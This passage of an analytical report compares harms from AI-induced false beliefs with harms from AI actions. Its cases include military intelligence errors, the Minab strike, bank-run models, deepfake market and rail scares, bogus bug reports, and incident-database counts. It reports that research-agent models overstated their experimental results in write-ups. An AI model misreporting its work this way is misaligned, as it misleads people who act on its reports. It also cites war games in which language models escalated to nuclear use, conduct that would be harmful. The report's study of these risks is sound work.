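A second source that didn't depend on the first prevented disaster in 1979. AI threatens this check when it merges many sources into one conclusion. If a warning system combined satellite and radar data and displayed "attack under way, 95% confidence", an officer who saw only that message couldn't tell that the radar screens were empty. The chatbot in the ship case had combined public and secret material in a similar way, so a reader of the finished report would have had to separate the material again to see which piece supported the claim about the cargo.

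AI also makes a false story easier to believe. Petrov noticed that an attack with only five missiles made no sense, but a language model asked to explain it could easily produce a reason, such as a limited strike to blind the Soviet command before the main attack. The persuasion experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting invented facts in a fluent argument, though none of them involved officers with technical training.

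A year before CNN's story, retired general Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's Project Maven and later its first joint AI centre, warned of a risk similar to the ship case. His *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) argues that AI used in ordinary intelligence work may shape a nuclear decision without decision makers knowing. A small error in one system can spread to others and grow, and stress makes automation bias worse. Adversaries could add to the confusion with deepfake statements by military leaders. Shanahan wants leaders to require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. Disclosure would have given readers of the ship report the same reason for doubt that Petrov had.

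Existing agreements mostly address something else. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This targets the action pathway but leaves open what a president has read before deciding. Shanahan considers automated launch authority among the gravest dangers, but also relatively easy to understand and forbid. Nobody can simply forbid AI from influencing what officials believe, because the influence can come through hundreds of ordinary systems. (The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications.)

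It is uncertain how soon this will matter inside the nuclear system. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems, but thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues judged it likely that the US, Russia and China would all explore nuclear uses of AI.

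AI could also strengthen some of these checks. Software trained to recognize sunlight on clouds might have quickly dismissed the 1983 alarm. AI could compare every alarm with the raw sensor data and list any discrepancies, or search for innocent explanations of a strange cargo entry. Shanahan lists better early warning and more consistent tracking among the possible benefits. These benefits could make war less likely, but Shanahan expects the risks of making decisions much faster, or with less human involvement, to outweigh them.

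I think the answer depends mainly on how commanders use the time AI saves. AI can do an hour's analysis in a minute, and a commander can spend the other 59 minutes checking it or act 59 minutes sooner.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, has said that speed defines victory in the age of AI, Europa Press reported. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may already move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

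### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible. The US had the building on record as an Iranian naval facility, so a false belief led to the harm. Whether AI helped produce that belief is disputed.

Investigators reportedly found an old-fashioned record-keeping failure. An analyst had noticed changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, and commanders never saw the note. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the images they relied on were seven years old, according to American press reports summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s,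 and people still enter its data by hand. Vetting, a further check of the intelligence behind a target, was optional, and it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out.

Reports are less specific about AI's role. Maven, the Palantir targeting system that included Anthropic's model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The findings that The Decoder describes don't establish that Maven proposed the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November. The three senators' letter, again relying on public reports, refers to an AI targeting platform that used outdated data.

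Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported that month. If a human made the final decision, a machine didn't choose to kill, but it could still have misinformed that person.

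AI's role depends on facts that only the military has. If Maven recommended the school from the old entry and officers trusted the recommendation, AI passed on a falsehood that people had created. If officers took the target straight from the database, AI had no part in the belief. It could still have contributed by making the list so long that nobody had time to check each entry. A list of 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds, although many officers would have shared the work.

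The Belgrade bombing shows that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. On the public evidence, Minab looks more like a database failure that AI may have sped up than a false belief that AI produced, so it should not be counted as a confirmed case of an AI-produced false belief. Some targeting experts think an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could have flagged the building for human review.

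### War games with AI players and AI advisers

Most of the well-known war-game experiments put AI in command. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and no model ever chose to give in. Desmarais's *AI on the battlefield* reports that the models in Payne's study almost always threatened nuclear use. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five older models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

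In these games the AI makes the decisions, so they test harm from AI actions. They bear on advice only indirectly, because a model that escalates as a leader might also recommend escalation as an adviser. Even then, "you should strike first" is a bad recommendation, not a false belief about the world. The models also had only the information the game provided, and no real country was at risk, so their choices may be a poor guide to how they would behave in a real command post.

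Testing the belief pathway requires people who receive AI advice and then decide for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave the same way, giving everyone a short introductory course could make overreliance worse.

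In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), volunteers in a simulated drone mission decided from brief images whether each target was an enemy or a civilian, then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's advice was random. When it contradicted their decisions, the volunteers changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

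This experiment is the closest match to the ship case, and it suggests that people defer to a machine even about killing. But the volunteers had seen each image only briefly and had no other information, whereas real officers have colleagues, competing sources and, usually, more time. Neither experiment gave a team of officers a polished but false intelligence report and asked whether to board a foreign ship, so we don't know how large the effect would be in that setting.

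### What the halted operation says about human checking

Defenders of military AI can point out that officials reread the report, found the error and called off the ship operation before anyone got hurt. People also caught the errors of 1979 and 1983. On this view, the system worked, and the chatbot's mistake was one of the many bad leads that intelligence agencies routinely deal with.

This argument has some merit. Human analysts also make mistakes, which is why militaries have layers of review. If officers routinely reject false AI findings at their desks, those cases never reach the news, and the public hears only about the one that wasn't caught until the runway.

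But a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A process that catches 99% of errors would almost certainly have caught this one, but a process that catches half of them would have had an even chance. The episode therefore only about doubles the odds that the process is the better of the two. Failures can also stay hidden, since a raid based on a false report may look like an ordinary raid that found nothing. Without a system for reporting near misses, outsiders can't tell whether hidden failures or hidden near misses are more common.

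The error was also found worryingly late. The report had already passed through the military's distribution system and into an operational plan, so the earlier checks had either failed or not existed. *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying the results. In November 2026, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

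Doubt can stop an operation only if it reaches someone who is willing to wait. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the commander's doubts arrived on the same day as the decision to strike, and the strike went ahead. At Minab, an analyst's note sat in the wrong system for years. The officials who stopped the ship operation had the authority and apparently enough time, but a faster operation might not have given them that time.

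The senators want standards under which no intelligence report contains an AI-generated error. No agency could prevent every error, with or without AI. A more realistic rule would require every report to identify AI-generated findings and link them to the original material. It would also require an independent source before anyone acts against a nuclear-armed country. Checking a cargo list by hand takes far less time than moving a boarding team into position.

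## Can AI falsehoods cause panic or misdirect money and effort?

A false intelligence report is dangerous because a few officials can act on it with force. Falsehoods can also do damage when many people each make a small decision based on them, such as moving their savings or spending an afternoon on a software bug that doesn't exist. The best-documented scares from AI-made falsehoods have been brief. One affected the American stock market for about ten minutes, and another affected a British railway line for an hour and a half. Wasted effort gets less attention, but it happens every working day, and nobody has calculated the total.

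### How a rumour can empty a sound bank

A bank run is the standard example of a self-fulfilling panic. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the best-known model of bank runs in 1983, and a much simpler version shows the idea.

A bank has 100 depositors with $1 each. It keeps $20 in cash and has lent out the other $80. The borrowers will all repay in time, so the bank is sound, but if it has to sell the loans in a hurry it gets only half price. Twenty people can withdraw without any trouble. To pay the 21st, the bank has to sell $2 of loans to raise $1, and the loss falls on the people who wait. If $w$ people withdraw, where $w$ is between 20 and 60, each of the others is left with

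$$\frac{80 - 2(w - 20)}{100 - w} = \frac{120 - 2w}{100 - w}$$

| Withdrawals | Each person who leaves gets | Each person who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1 | $1 |
| 30 | $1 | $0.86 |
| 40 | $1 | $0.67 |
| 50 | $1 | $0.40 |
| 60 | $1 | Nothing |
| 100 | $1 for the first 60 in the queue, nothing for the rest | Nobody waits |

A depositor who expects more than 20 withdrawals therefore does better to withdraw too, whatever she thinks of the bank. Suppose she knows that a rumour about the bank is false. She expects 10 people to withdraw for ordinary reasons and guesses that another 15 will believe the rumour. With 25 withdrawals, waiting would leave her with 93 cents, so she takes out her dollar. If the other 99 depositors reason the same way, the bank fails even though none of them believed the rumour.

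The damaging false belief was about the other depositors, and the run made it true, much as the investors' selling made the oracle's forecast of a market fall correct. Investors may also act on false stories for a less calculated reason. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that part of us may keep treating a story as true after we know it is false. A bank run can happen without this weakness, even when every depositor is sensible.

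A correction has to assure each depositor that the others have heard it too, or that her money is safe whatever they do. A private call from the bank saying that it is sound only tells her what she already knew. Deposit insurance provides the second assurance, up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank in the United States. Most of the money at Silicon Valley Bank was above that limit, and in 2023 its depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours. The Star's *AI-generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025) gives this case as the reason regulators worry about social media. However, the bank had real losses, and AI didn't start the run.

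### Would people really move their money?

Two British companies, Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper Communications, used AI to create false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that bank customers' money wasn't safe, then showed samples to the public. Of 500 people polled, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) reports that about 80% said they were likely to share the material.

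From these answers the researchers projected that £10 of targeted advertising could shift up to £1 million in deposits. The poll is weak evidence for that figure, because respondents had just been shown the material and asked about it, whereas most people scroll past an advert. Respondents also only had to say what they would do. In the persuasion experiments, the messages that changed people's opinions most weren't the ones that got them to sign a petition, and moving a bank account takes more effort than signing a petition.

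In the toy bank, the outcome depends heavily on what share of the people who see the rumour act on it. With ten ordinary withdrawals, it takes 11 more to start the trouble. If a third of the people who see the rumour act on it, it has to reach about 33 of the 100 depositors. If only one in 30 acts, it could reach all of them and produce three or four extra withdrawals, which the bank would pay from its cash. The rumour would still cause trouble if depositors overestimated one another's fear, and a newspaper story saying that 60% of people would move their money might lead them to do so.

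AI could also speed up a bank run that has already started. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned on November 16, 2026 that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond. Barr was also concerned about traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data. If an agent reads a false story and empties its owner's account while the owner sleeps, the harm comes through the action pathway, because the owner never believed the story. If the owner reads the story and tells the agent to withdraw, the case is mixed, because the owner's false belief prompts the withdrawal and the agent only speeds it up.

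Depositors' slowness currently protects banks. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) gives technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as two reasons why agents won't move everyone's deposits soon. People who don't bother to switch accounts for a better interest rate may not withdraw their money over a rumour either. An agent doesn't have that inertia, and the toy bank's 20% cash reserve offers much less protection if the withdrawals arrive in one minute instead of one week.

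### The Pentagon image

On May 22, 2023, a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. There had been no explosion. Russia's state-backed outlet RT, which had more than three million followers, and an account posing as Bloomberg News both repeated the report, according to a fact check in Dogwood. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by about 0.3% and rebounded after people learned the picture was a hoax. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) said this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

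The scare was brief. TRT World says it lasted at least ten minutes, and Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) reports that the index was back above its starting level by 10:11. Snopes says only that the image may have moved the market and that AI may have made it. The timing is consistent with the image causing the drop, since the index fell 0.26% in the four minutes after one prominent account posted it, but share prices move by that much on many mornings without any report of an explosion.

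A fall of 0.3% took roughly $100 billion off the value of the companies in the index, but hardly any of that was a loss to the world. The companies still had the same factories and customers, and someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the bottom lost about $30 to whoever bought them. A crash does lasting damage when it forces borrowers into bankruptcy or makes firms cancel investments, and ten minutes is too short for either.

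A false report made without AI caused a bigger scare in April 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The S&P 500 fell by almost 1%, about three times as far as in 2023, and recovered within minutes. The report came from a source that traders trusted, which seems to have mattered more than a picture.

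An analyst told TRT World that trading programs had probably picked up the fake news of an explosion in 2023. To the extent that programs sold the shares, the fall in prices did not depend on anyone believing the news, so that part of it was not a harm from false beliefs. The proportion of selling done by programs is unknown, but it would affect the remedy, because educating investors about deepfakes would not change how a program reacts to posts containing the word "explosion".

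### The bridge at Lancaster

The second case did more tangible harm. On the night of December 3, 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in northwest England. It caused no reported damage, but a picture soon appeared online that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Misbar (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, learned of the picture at half past midnight and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge.

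Engineers inspected the bridge and found nothing wrong. Services had stopped for about an hour and a half, and 32 passenger and freight trains were late, according to 1News (2025), which describes the picture as a suspected AI fake. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) classes the event as an AI incident rather than a hazard because the disruption happened. The event belongs to the belief pathway under the sorting test because somebody used AI to make a false picture, and people stopped the trains because they thought it might be real.

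"Panic" is the wrong word for what Network Rail did. Hendy (2025), in *Railways*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, says it treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, and that was surely right. Say a needless stop costs £50,000 and a train on a broken bridge costs £50 million in deaths and damage. (Both numbers are invented.) Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the picture is real exceeds

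$$\frac{50{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

A hoaxer can exploit this, because the fake doesn't have to convince anybody. It only has to look as if it might be real.

Repeated hoaxes would be worse than any single one because they can lead staff to ignore real warnings. If one alarming picture in 100 is real, staff should stop the trains every time. But if cheap image tools make fakes 20 times as common, and the number of broken bridges stays the same, only one picture is real for every 1,980 fakes. That is below the threshold, so the railway does better on average by ignoring every picture, including the next real one. An operator can avoid this by making checks cheap. A camera pointed at the bridge would settle the question in a minute for far less than £50,000.

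### Crowds panic less than people suppose

Both hoaxes fooled professionals, who had procedures for a sudden threat. Research on disasters suggests that a convincing fake that reached the general public would be unlikely to make crowds trample each other as they fled a city. From the 1950s onwards, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli collected accounts of how people behaved in fires, explosions and earthquakes, and found that headlong, selfish flight was rare. Lee Clarke's *Panic* (2002) came to the same conclusion from later disasters.

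John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher (2009), in *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, studied newspaper reports, archived accounts and interviews with survivors of the 2005 London bombings. People trapped in smoke-filled trains mostly helped strangers, even when they thought they might die. Survivors often used the word "panic", but they meant that people had been afraid.

Famous media panics also tend to have been smaller than reported. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued in 2013 that newspapers had largely made up the mass hysteria in which Americans supposedly fled from Martians during a 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*. A ratings survey that night found only about 2% of its respondents listening to the programme, and hardly any of those listeners seem to have fled.

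This is good evidence against stampedes, but much weaker evidence about runs on banks or shops. Survivors in a train can see each other and cooperate, whereas depositors using a banking app can't see who else is withdrawing, and most wouldn't think of leaving their money in the bank to help a stranger. They can ruin the bank without panicking. So a fake that frightens people in the street is probably less dangerous than one that gives each person a private reason to act before the others do.

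### The outages of November 2026

The largest recent scare involving AI came from real events. On November 11, 2026, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. On November 16, payments were delayed for JPMorgan Chase's customers. The next day, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network had problems (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

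Suspicion fell on hackers and on AI. Some people blamed the grounding of flights on an AI tool that the aviation agency was introducing, reports Sabin (2026), in *Bots amplified conspiracy theories and panic about recent tech outages*, and Senator Josh Hawley said it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world" if the failures weren't connected. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link or an attack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI and agents hadn't caused its failure. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has tied that to the outages.)

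Hawley's remark underrates coincidence. Assume that large organisations suffer one serious outage a week on average, at random. The chance of five or more in any given week is

$$1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{24}\right) \approx 0.0037$$

which looks tiny, but over 52 weeks it comes to about 17%. A week like that would turn up roughly once every five or six years with nobody behind it. If something doubled the average to two a week, it would turn up about every 19 weeks. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, quotes a columnist who called the cluster a "lumpy coincidence". The real numbers are uncertain, but outage reports collected by Downdetector, cited by Sabin, point the same way: it was the worst week in a year, though not unprecedented over a longer period.

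AI may well have doubled outages from their average level by correctly reporting software flaws. AI tools had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites, and in October organisations rushed to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, hadn't come back up after this patching. Mathis cites a report that most of the failures came from such repairs, but that goes further than the companies' own explanations. Apple, for instance, mentioned only an internal update. Walker (2026) suggests in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages were probably unconnected, though the weaknesses behind them might be connected. In all of these accounts the AI output was accurate, so the harm didn't come from false beliefs.

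Rumours spread while people waited for explanations of the outages. Someone fabricated a statement by JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, which added to speculation about North Korean and Russian hackers. PeakMetrics, a company that monitors social media, estimated that suspected bots wrote about 30% of the posts promoting conspiracy theories, so about 70% would have appeared without them. Bots were nearly as active in other posts about the software company Workday's outage, where they accounted for 34% of the conspiracy posts and 27% of the rest. PeakMetrics didn't say that AI had written the bots' posts, and a bot can repost a message without a language model.

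Anonymous cryptocurrency accounts warned that banks and the internet would shut down on November 17 and that people would find their balances at zero. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) traces the rumour to a routine test of the national emergency alert system planned for that afternoon. There were some real outages that day, but no blackout. The accounts had also urged their followers to hold cryptocurrency, so their motive may have been financial.

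Some people did stock up on emergency supplies. By one Sunday night, 21 of the 26 expensive generators on Costco's website had sold out, and an online survival shop reported sales up 450%. Shoppers also stocked up on propane, bottled water and camping gear, according to Mion (2026) in *Walmart shoppers stocked up on emergency supplies after series of tech outages*. An analyst at Mizuho Securities attributed the buying to the outages, the stopped flights and "apocalyptic concerns flaring up across social media", according to CBS News' *Costco sees surge in panic buying after string of tech outages*.

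The dates don't fit that explanation very well. In *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that the buying began more than two weeks before Microsoft's failure, around the time the British government told families to store three days of water, food and cash. The surge was also modest. Mizuho put Costco's growth at 11% to 12% in late October and early November, up from about 8%, and holiday shopping may explain part of that. By comparison, American toilet paper sales on March 12, 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, were 734% higher than a year before.

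A household that buys water and batteries after its bank's systems fail may not believe anything false. Some buyers surely believed in the blackout, but nobody has separated them from those who had simply read the government's advice, so the episode should not count as a panic caused by AI falsehoods. It does show that a falsehood needs to add little alarm when people are already worried and official explanations are slow. During Microsoft's outage, speculative posts nearly tripled on the second day.

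### What uncaught errors cost

Most false beliefs from AI cause nothing as visible as a stopped train. They lead somebody to spend money or time on the wrong thing. A simple formula gives the expected loss:

$$\text{loss} = N \times e \times u \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions that rely on AI output, $e$ is the error rate, $u$ is the share of errors that nobody catches in time, and $c$ is the average cost of an uncaught error. For a million decisions, with errors in 2% of them, a tenth of the errors uncaught, and $500 lost each time:

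$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \times \$500 = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

The loss is only $1 per decision, so nobody notices it. A company that loses $500 on a wrong order will write it off, and the loss will never appear in an incident database. The four factors multiply, so halving any one halves the loss. In practice, developers mostly control $e$, while $u$ depends on the people who use the answers and how much time they have.

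The formula leaves out the cost of catching errors. If somebody spends two minutes checking each of the million answers, at $30 an hour, the checking costs another $1 million. Falsehoods can therefore be expensive even when people catch all of them, as with false bug reports.

### Reports of bugs that don't exist

Daniel Stenberg leads the volunteers who maintain curl, a data-transfer program that runs in billions of phones, cars and other devices. The project used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg wrote that about a fifth of the year's reports were AI-generated nonsense and that only about 5% of all reports described real vulnerabilities. The fake reports could look thorough, with invented functions and plausible descriptions of attacks.

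Three or four members of the seven-person security team typically looked at each report, for anywhere from half an hour to three hours each. With about two reports a week, a fifth of them AI nonsense, and an hour for each reader, the waste comes to

$$104 \times 0.2 \times 3.5 \approx 73 \text{ hours a year}$$

At $100 an hour, 73 hours of checking comes to $7,300, which is a trivial sum for a company, but those hours can be most of the time that volunteers with a few spare hours a week have to give. Almost all the errors were caught, so the formula would put the loss near zero if it left out the cost of checking.

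Someone hoping for a reward can generate a false report in a minute, but the maintainers then need several hours to show that it is false. Stenberg stopped the rewards at the end of January 2026. This removed the reason for sending false reports, but it also meant that people who found real flaws were no longer paid.

### Invented sources in advice to governments

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte published a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid the last instalment of its fee.

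A similar case followed in Canada. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with shortages of health workers. About six months after the plan's release, journalists at The Independent found at least four false citations in it. Deloitte stood by its recommendations in both countries.

If the recommendations were sound, the harm was limited to the fees, the corrections and some embarrassment. No public evidence shows that either government made a wrong decision about hiring nurses or keeping a penalty because of an invented source. But this defence is somewhat awkward, because it implies that the invented citations never supported the conclusions. Readers could also no longer take the reference list as a sign of careful work.

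In the formula, a case like this has a tiny $N$ and a very large possible $c$. A workforce plan can determine how hundreds of millions of dollars are spent. If an invented study shifted even 1% of $100 million to the wrong programme, the $1 million loss would equal that of the million routine decisions above. It would be much harder to trace, because the spending would look like an ordinary policy choice.

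### Overstated research results

AI systems that do research can mislead the people who decide what to try next. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The failures alone would have been harmless, but the models' write-ups overstated the results.

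Epoch noticed because it already had the human method to compare with. A laboratory that wants something new has no such yardstick, and must either repeat the experiments or trust the write-up. Say it receives 100 write-ups, half of them overstated, misses a fifth of the overstatements and spends $100,000 following up each one it missed:

$$100 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times \$100{,}000 = \$1{,}000{,}000$$

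A hundred expensive decisions can waste as much money as a million cheap ones. The lost time may matter more than the money, because a team might overlook a promising method while pursuing an exaggerated one. Human researchers exaggerate too, but laboratories have long experience of discounting their claims, and a person who repeatedly oversells results gets a reputation for it. A new AI model, however, arrives every few months, and nobody knows yet how far to trust it.

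### Setting the gains against the losses

These losses don't show that people would do better without AI advice, because people also make mistakes. If people without AI got 3% of the million routine decisions wrong and again missed a tenth of the errors, they would lose $1.5 million, compared with $1 million with AI. If the AI also saved a minute per decision, at $30 an hour, that would be worth another $500,000. Altogether, the AI would leave them $1 million better off, despite its errors.

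The advantage disappears if people stop checking. With the same error rate, the break-even point comes when they miss a fifth of the AI's errors instead of a tenth:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.2 \times \$500 = \$2{,}000{,}000$$

This equals the old losses plus the value of the time saved. Automation bias makes a shift of that size quite possible, and people may previously have spent part of the saved minute checking. An organisation that measures only the model's accuracy would see no change.

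AI has both helped and harmed software security. In autumn 2025, a few months after Stenberg's complaint, the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to examine curl's code and sent the project a long list of suspected faults. Many were genuine, and they led to about 50 fixes. The list was useful largely because Rogers understood the findings and filtered them before sending them. The PHP flaws were far more serious, because attackers who found them first could have used them against a large part of the web. Finding those flaws may well have done more good than all the hours wasted on false reports have done harm, even after subtracting the harm from the outages that followed.

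Nobody can properly weigh the gains against the losses, because the damage from an attack that never happened can't be measured. They also fall on different people, since every website owner benefits when a flaw is repaired, but only a few maintainers have to read the bogus reports. Requiring a small deposit, refunded for any report made in good faith, would shift some of the burden of checking back to people who send reports without reading them.

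## How do the two pathways compare in recorded incidents and expert forecasts?

Databases of AI incidents give some indication of which kind of harm is more common. They seem to contain about twice as many cases of harm through false belief as cases in which an AI system did the damage itself. Forecasts of catastrophe show the opposite pattern. In a 2026 study, experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 12.8% for false information. Both comparisons are less reliable than they look, because they depend on how people classified the cases and defined a catastrophe.

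### What people warned about and what happened

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks developers mention, the risks researchers mention and the harms journalists have reported. The developers' risks come from model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, collected from Hugging Face in July 2024. Of about 460,000 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, and these sections contained 37,401 mentions of a risk. The researchers' risks are the 967 then in MIT's repository. The reported harms come from the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents in January 2025, drawn from 4,406 press reports.

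Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. The model classified each risk and incident three times, and they kept a category if it came up at least twice.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
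| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to misalignment, accounted for under 1% of the incidents. It made up 7% of the entries in a later version of MIT's repository.

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook fraud, manipulation and misinformation, probably because these harms depend on human behaviour that is hard to predict. Regrouping the incidents by pathway supports this conclusion. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence made up 7%. Adding misinformation and overreliance brings the belief pathway to about 37%. System safety failures, the nearest match for the action pathway, made up 24%. Grouping the researchers' risks in a similar way gives 19% for each pathway.

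Both incident totals are too high, as were the totals for the researchers' risks. The fraud category, for example, includes fake sexual images, which humiliate their victims even if everyone knows they are fake. If half of the fraud cases were like that, the false-belief total would fall to about 30%. The action total would also fall if it excluded errors that did harm only because a person trusted them.

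A mismatch with past incidents doesn't prove the researchers wrong. People write down some risks because they haven't happened yet and would be terrible if they did. Rao and colleagues use this argument to defend the researchers' interest in slow social and environmental harms, and it also applies to misalignment.

### Weaknesses in the count

The developers' column is the weakest evidence because about 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and the percentages count every copy. A warning on one popular model can therefore be counted thousands of times because other people copied its model card, whether or not they considered the risk.

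The recorded incidents come from press reports, which cover some kinds of harm more than others. A deepfake of a prime minister is newsworthy and easy to see. A person who takes the wrong dose after asking a chatbot may never find out what went wrong, and a company whose AI agent wipes a database has good reason not to disclose it. Uneven coverage could therefore distort the record for either pathway.

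The database also counts each incident once, regardless of severity. One entry is about a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers, while another is about an image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll.

Weighting incidents by severity, the obvious remedy, is difficult because people disagree about severity. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ten incidents are too few to settle the matter, but a severity-weighted total would clearly depend a lot on who did the rating.

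Using a language model as the sorter probably matters less. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on risks that MIT's researchers had sorted by hand, it chose the same domain 83% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved misuse, misinformation and system safety, the three domains that matter most here, but many of the mismatched risks fitted more than one domain. A scam that spreads a false story, for example, is both misuse and misinformation, so a human sorter also has to choose between them arbitrarily.

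The data also end in January 2025, before AI agents were widely used. The figure of under 1% fairly summarizes how often people had reported AI systems pursuing their own goals by then, but it is a poor guide to 2026.

### The record in 2026

More recent counts show a large rise in the share of misuse.

| Count | Incidents | Malicious actors and misuse | System safety failures |
|---|---|---|---|
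| Rao and colleagues, to January 2025 | 869 | 22% | 24% |
| Giudici and colleagues, to June 2026 | 1,498 | 38% | 21% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, to September 2026 | 9,001 | 43% | 13% |

The middle row comes from Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, which used MIT's classification of the same incident database. Misinformation accounted for 196 entries, or 13%, the same share as before. The last row comes from Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), *Whose Risks Count?*, which merged three databases and removed duplicates. Their AI coder agreed closely with a human on a sample of 100 incidents (0.92, where 1 is perfect), so sorting incidents by kind seems much more reliable than rating their severity.

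The number of misuse cases rises from about 191 in the first row to 567 in the second, an increase equal to about 60% of the 629 incidents added in between. Part of this apparent rise comes from a change of method, because the two teams' models must have sorted some of the old incidents differently. Otherwise, there would have been only about eight new cases of discrimination and toxicity in 17 months, which is hard to believe.

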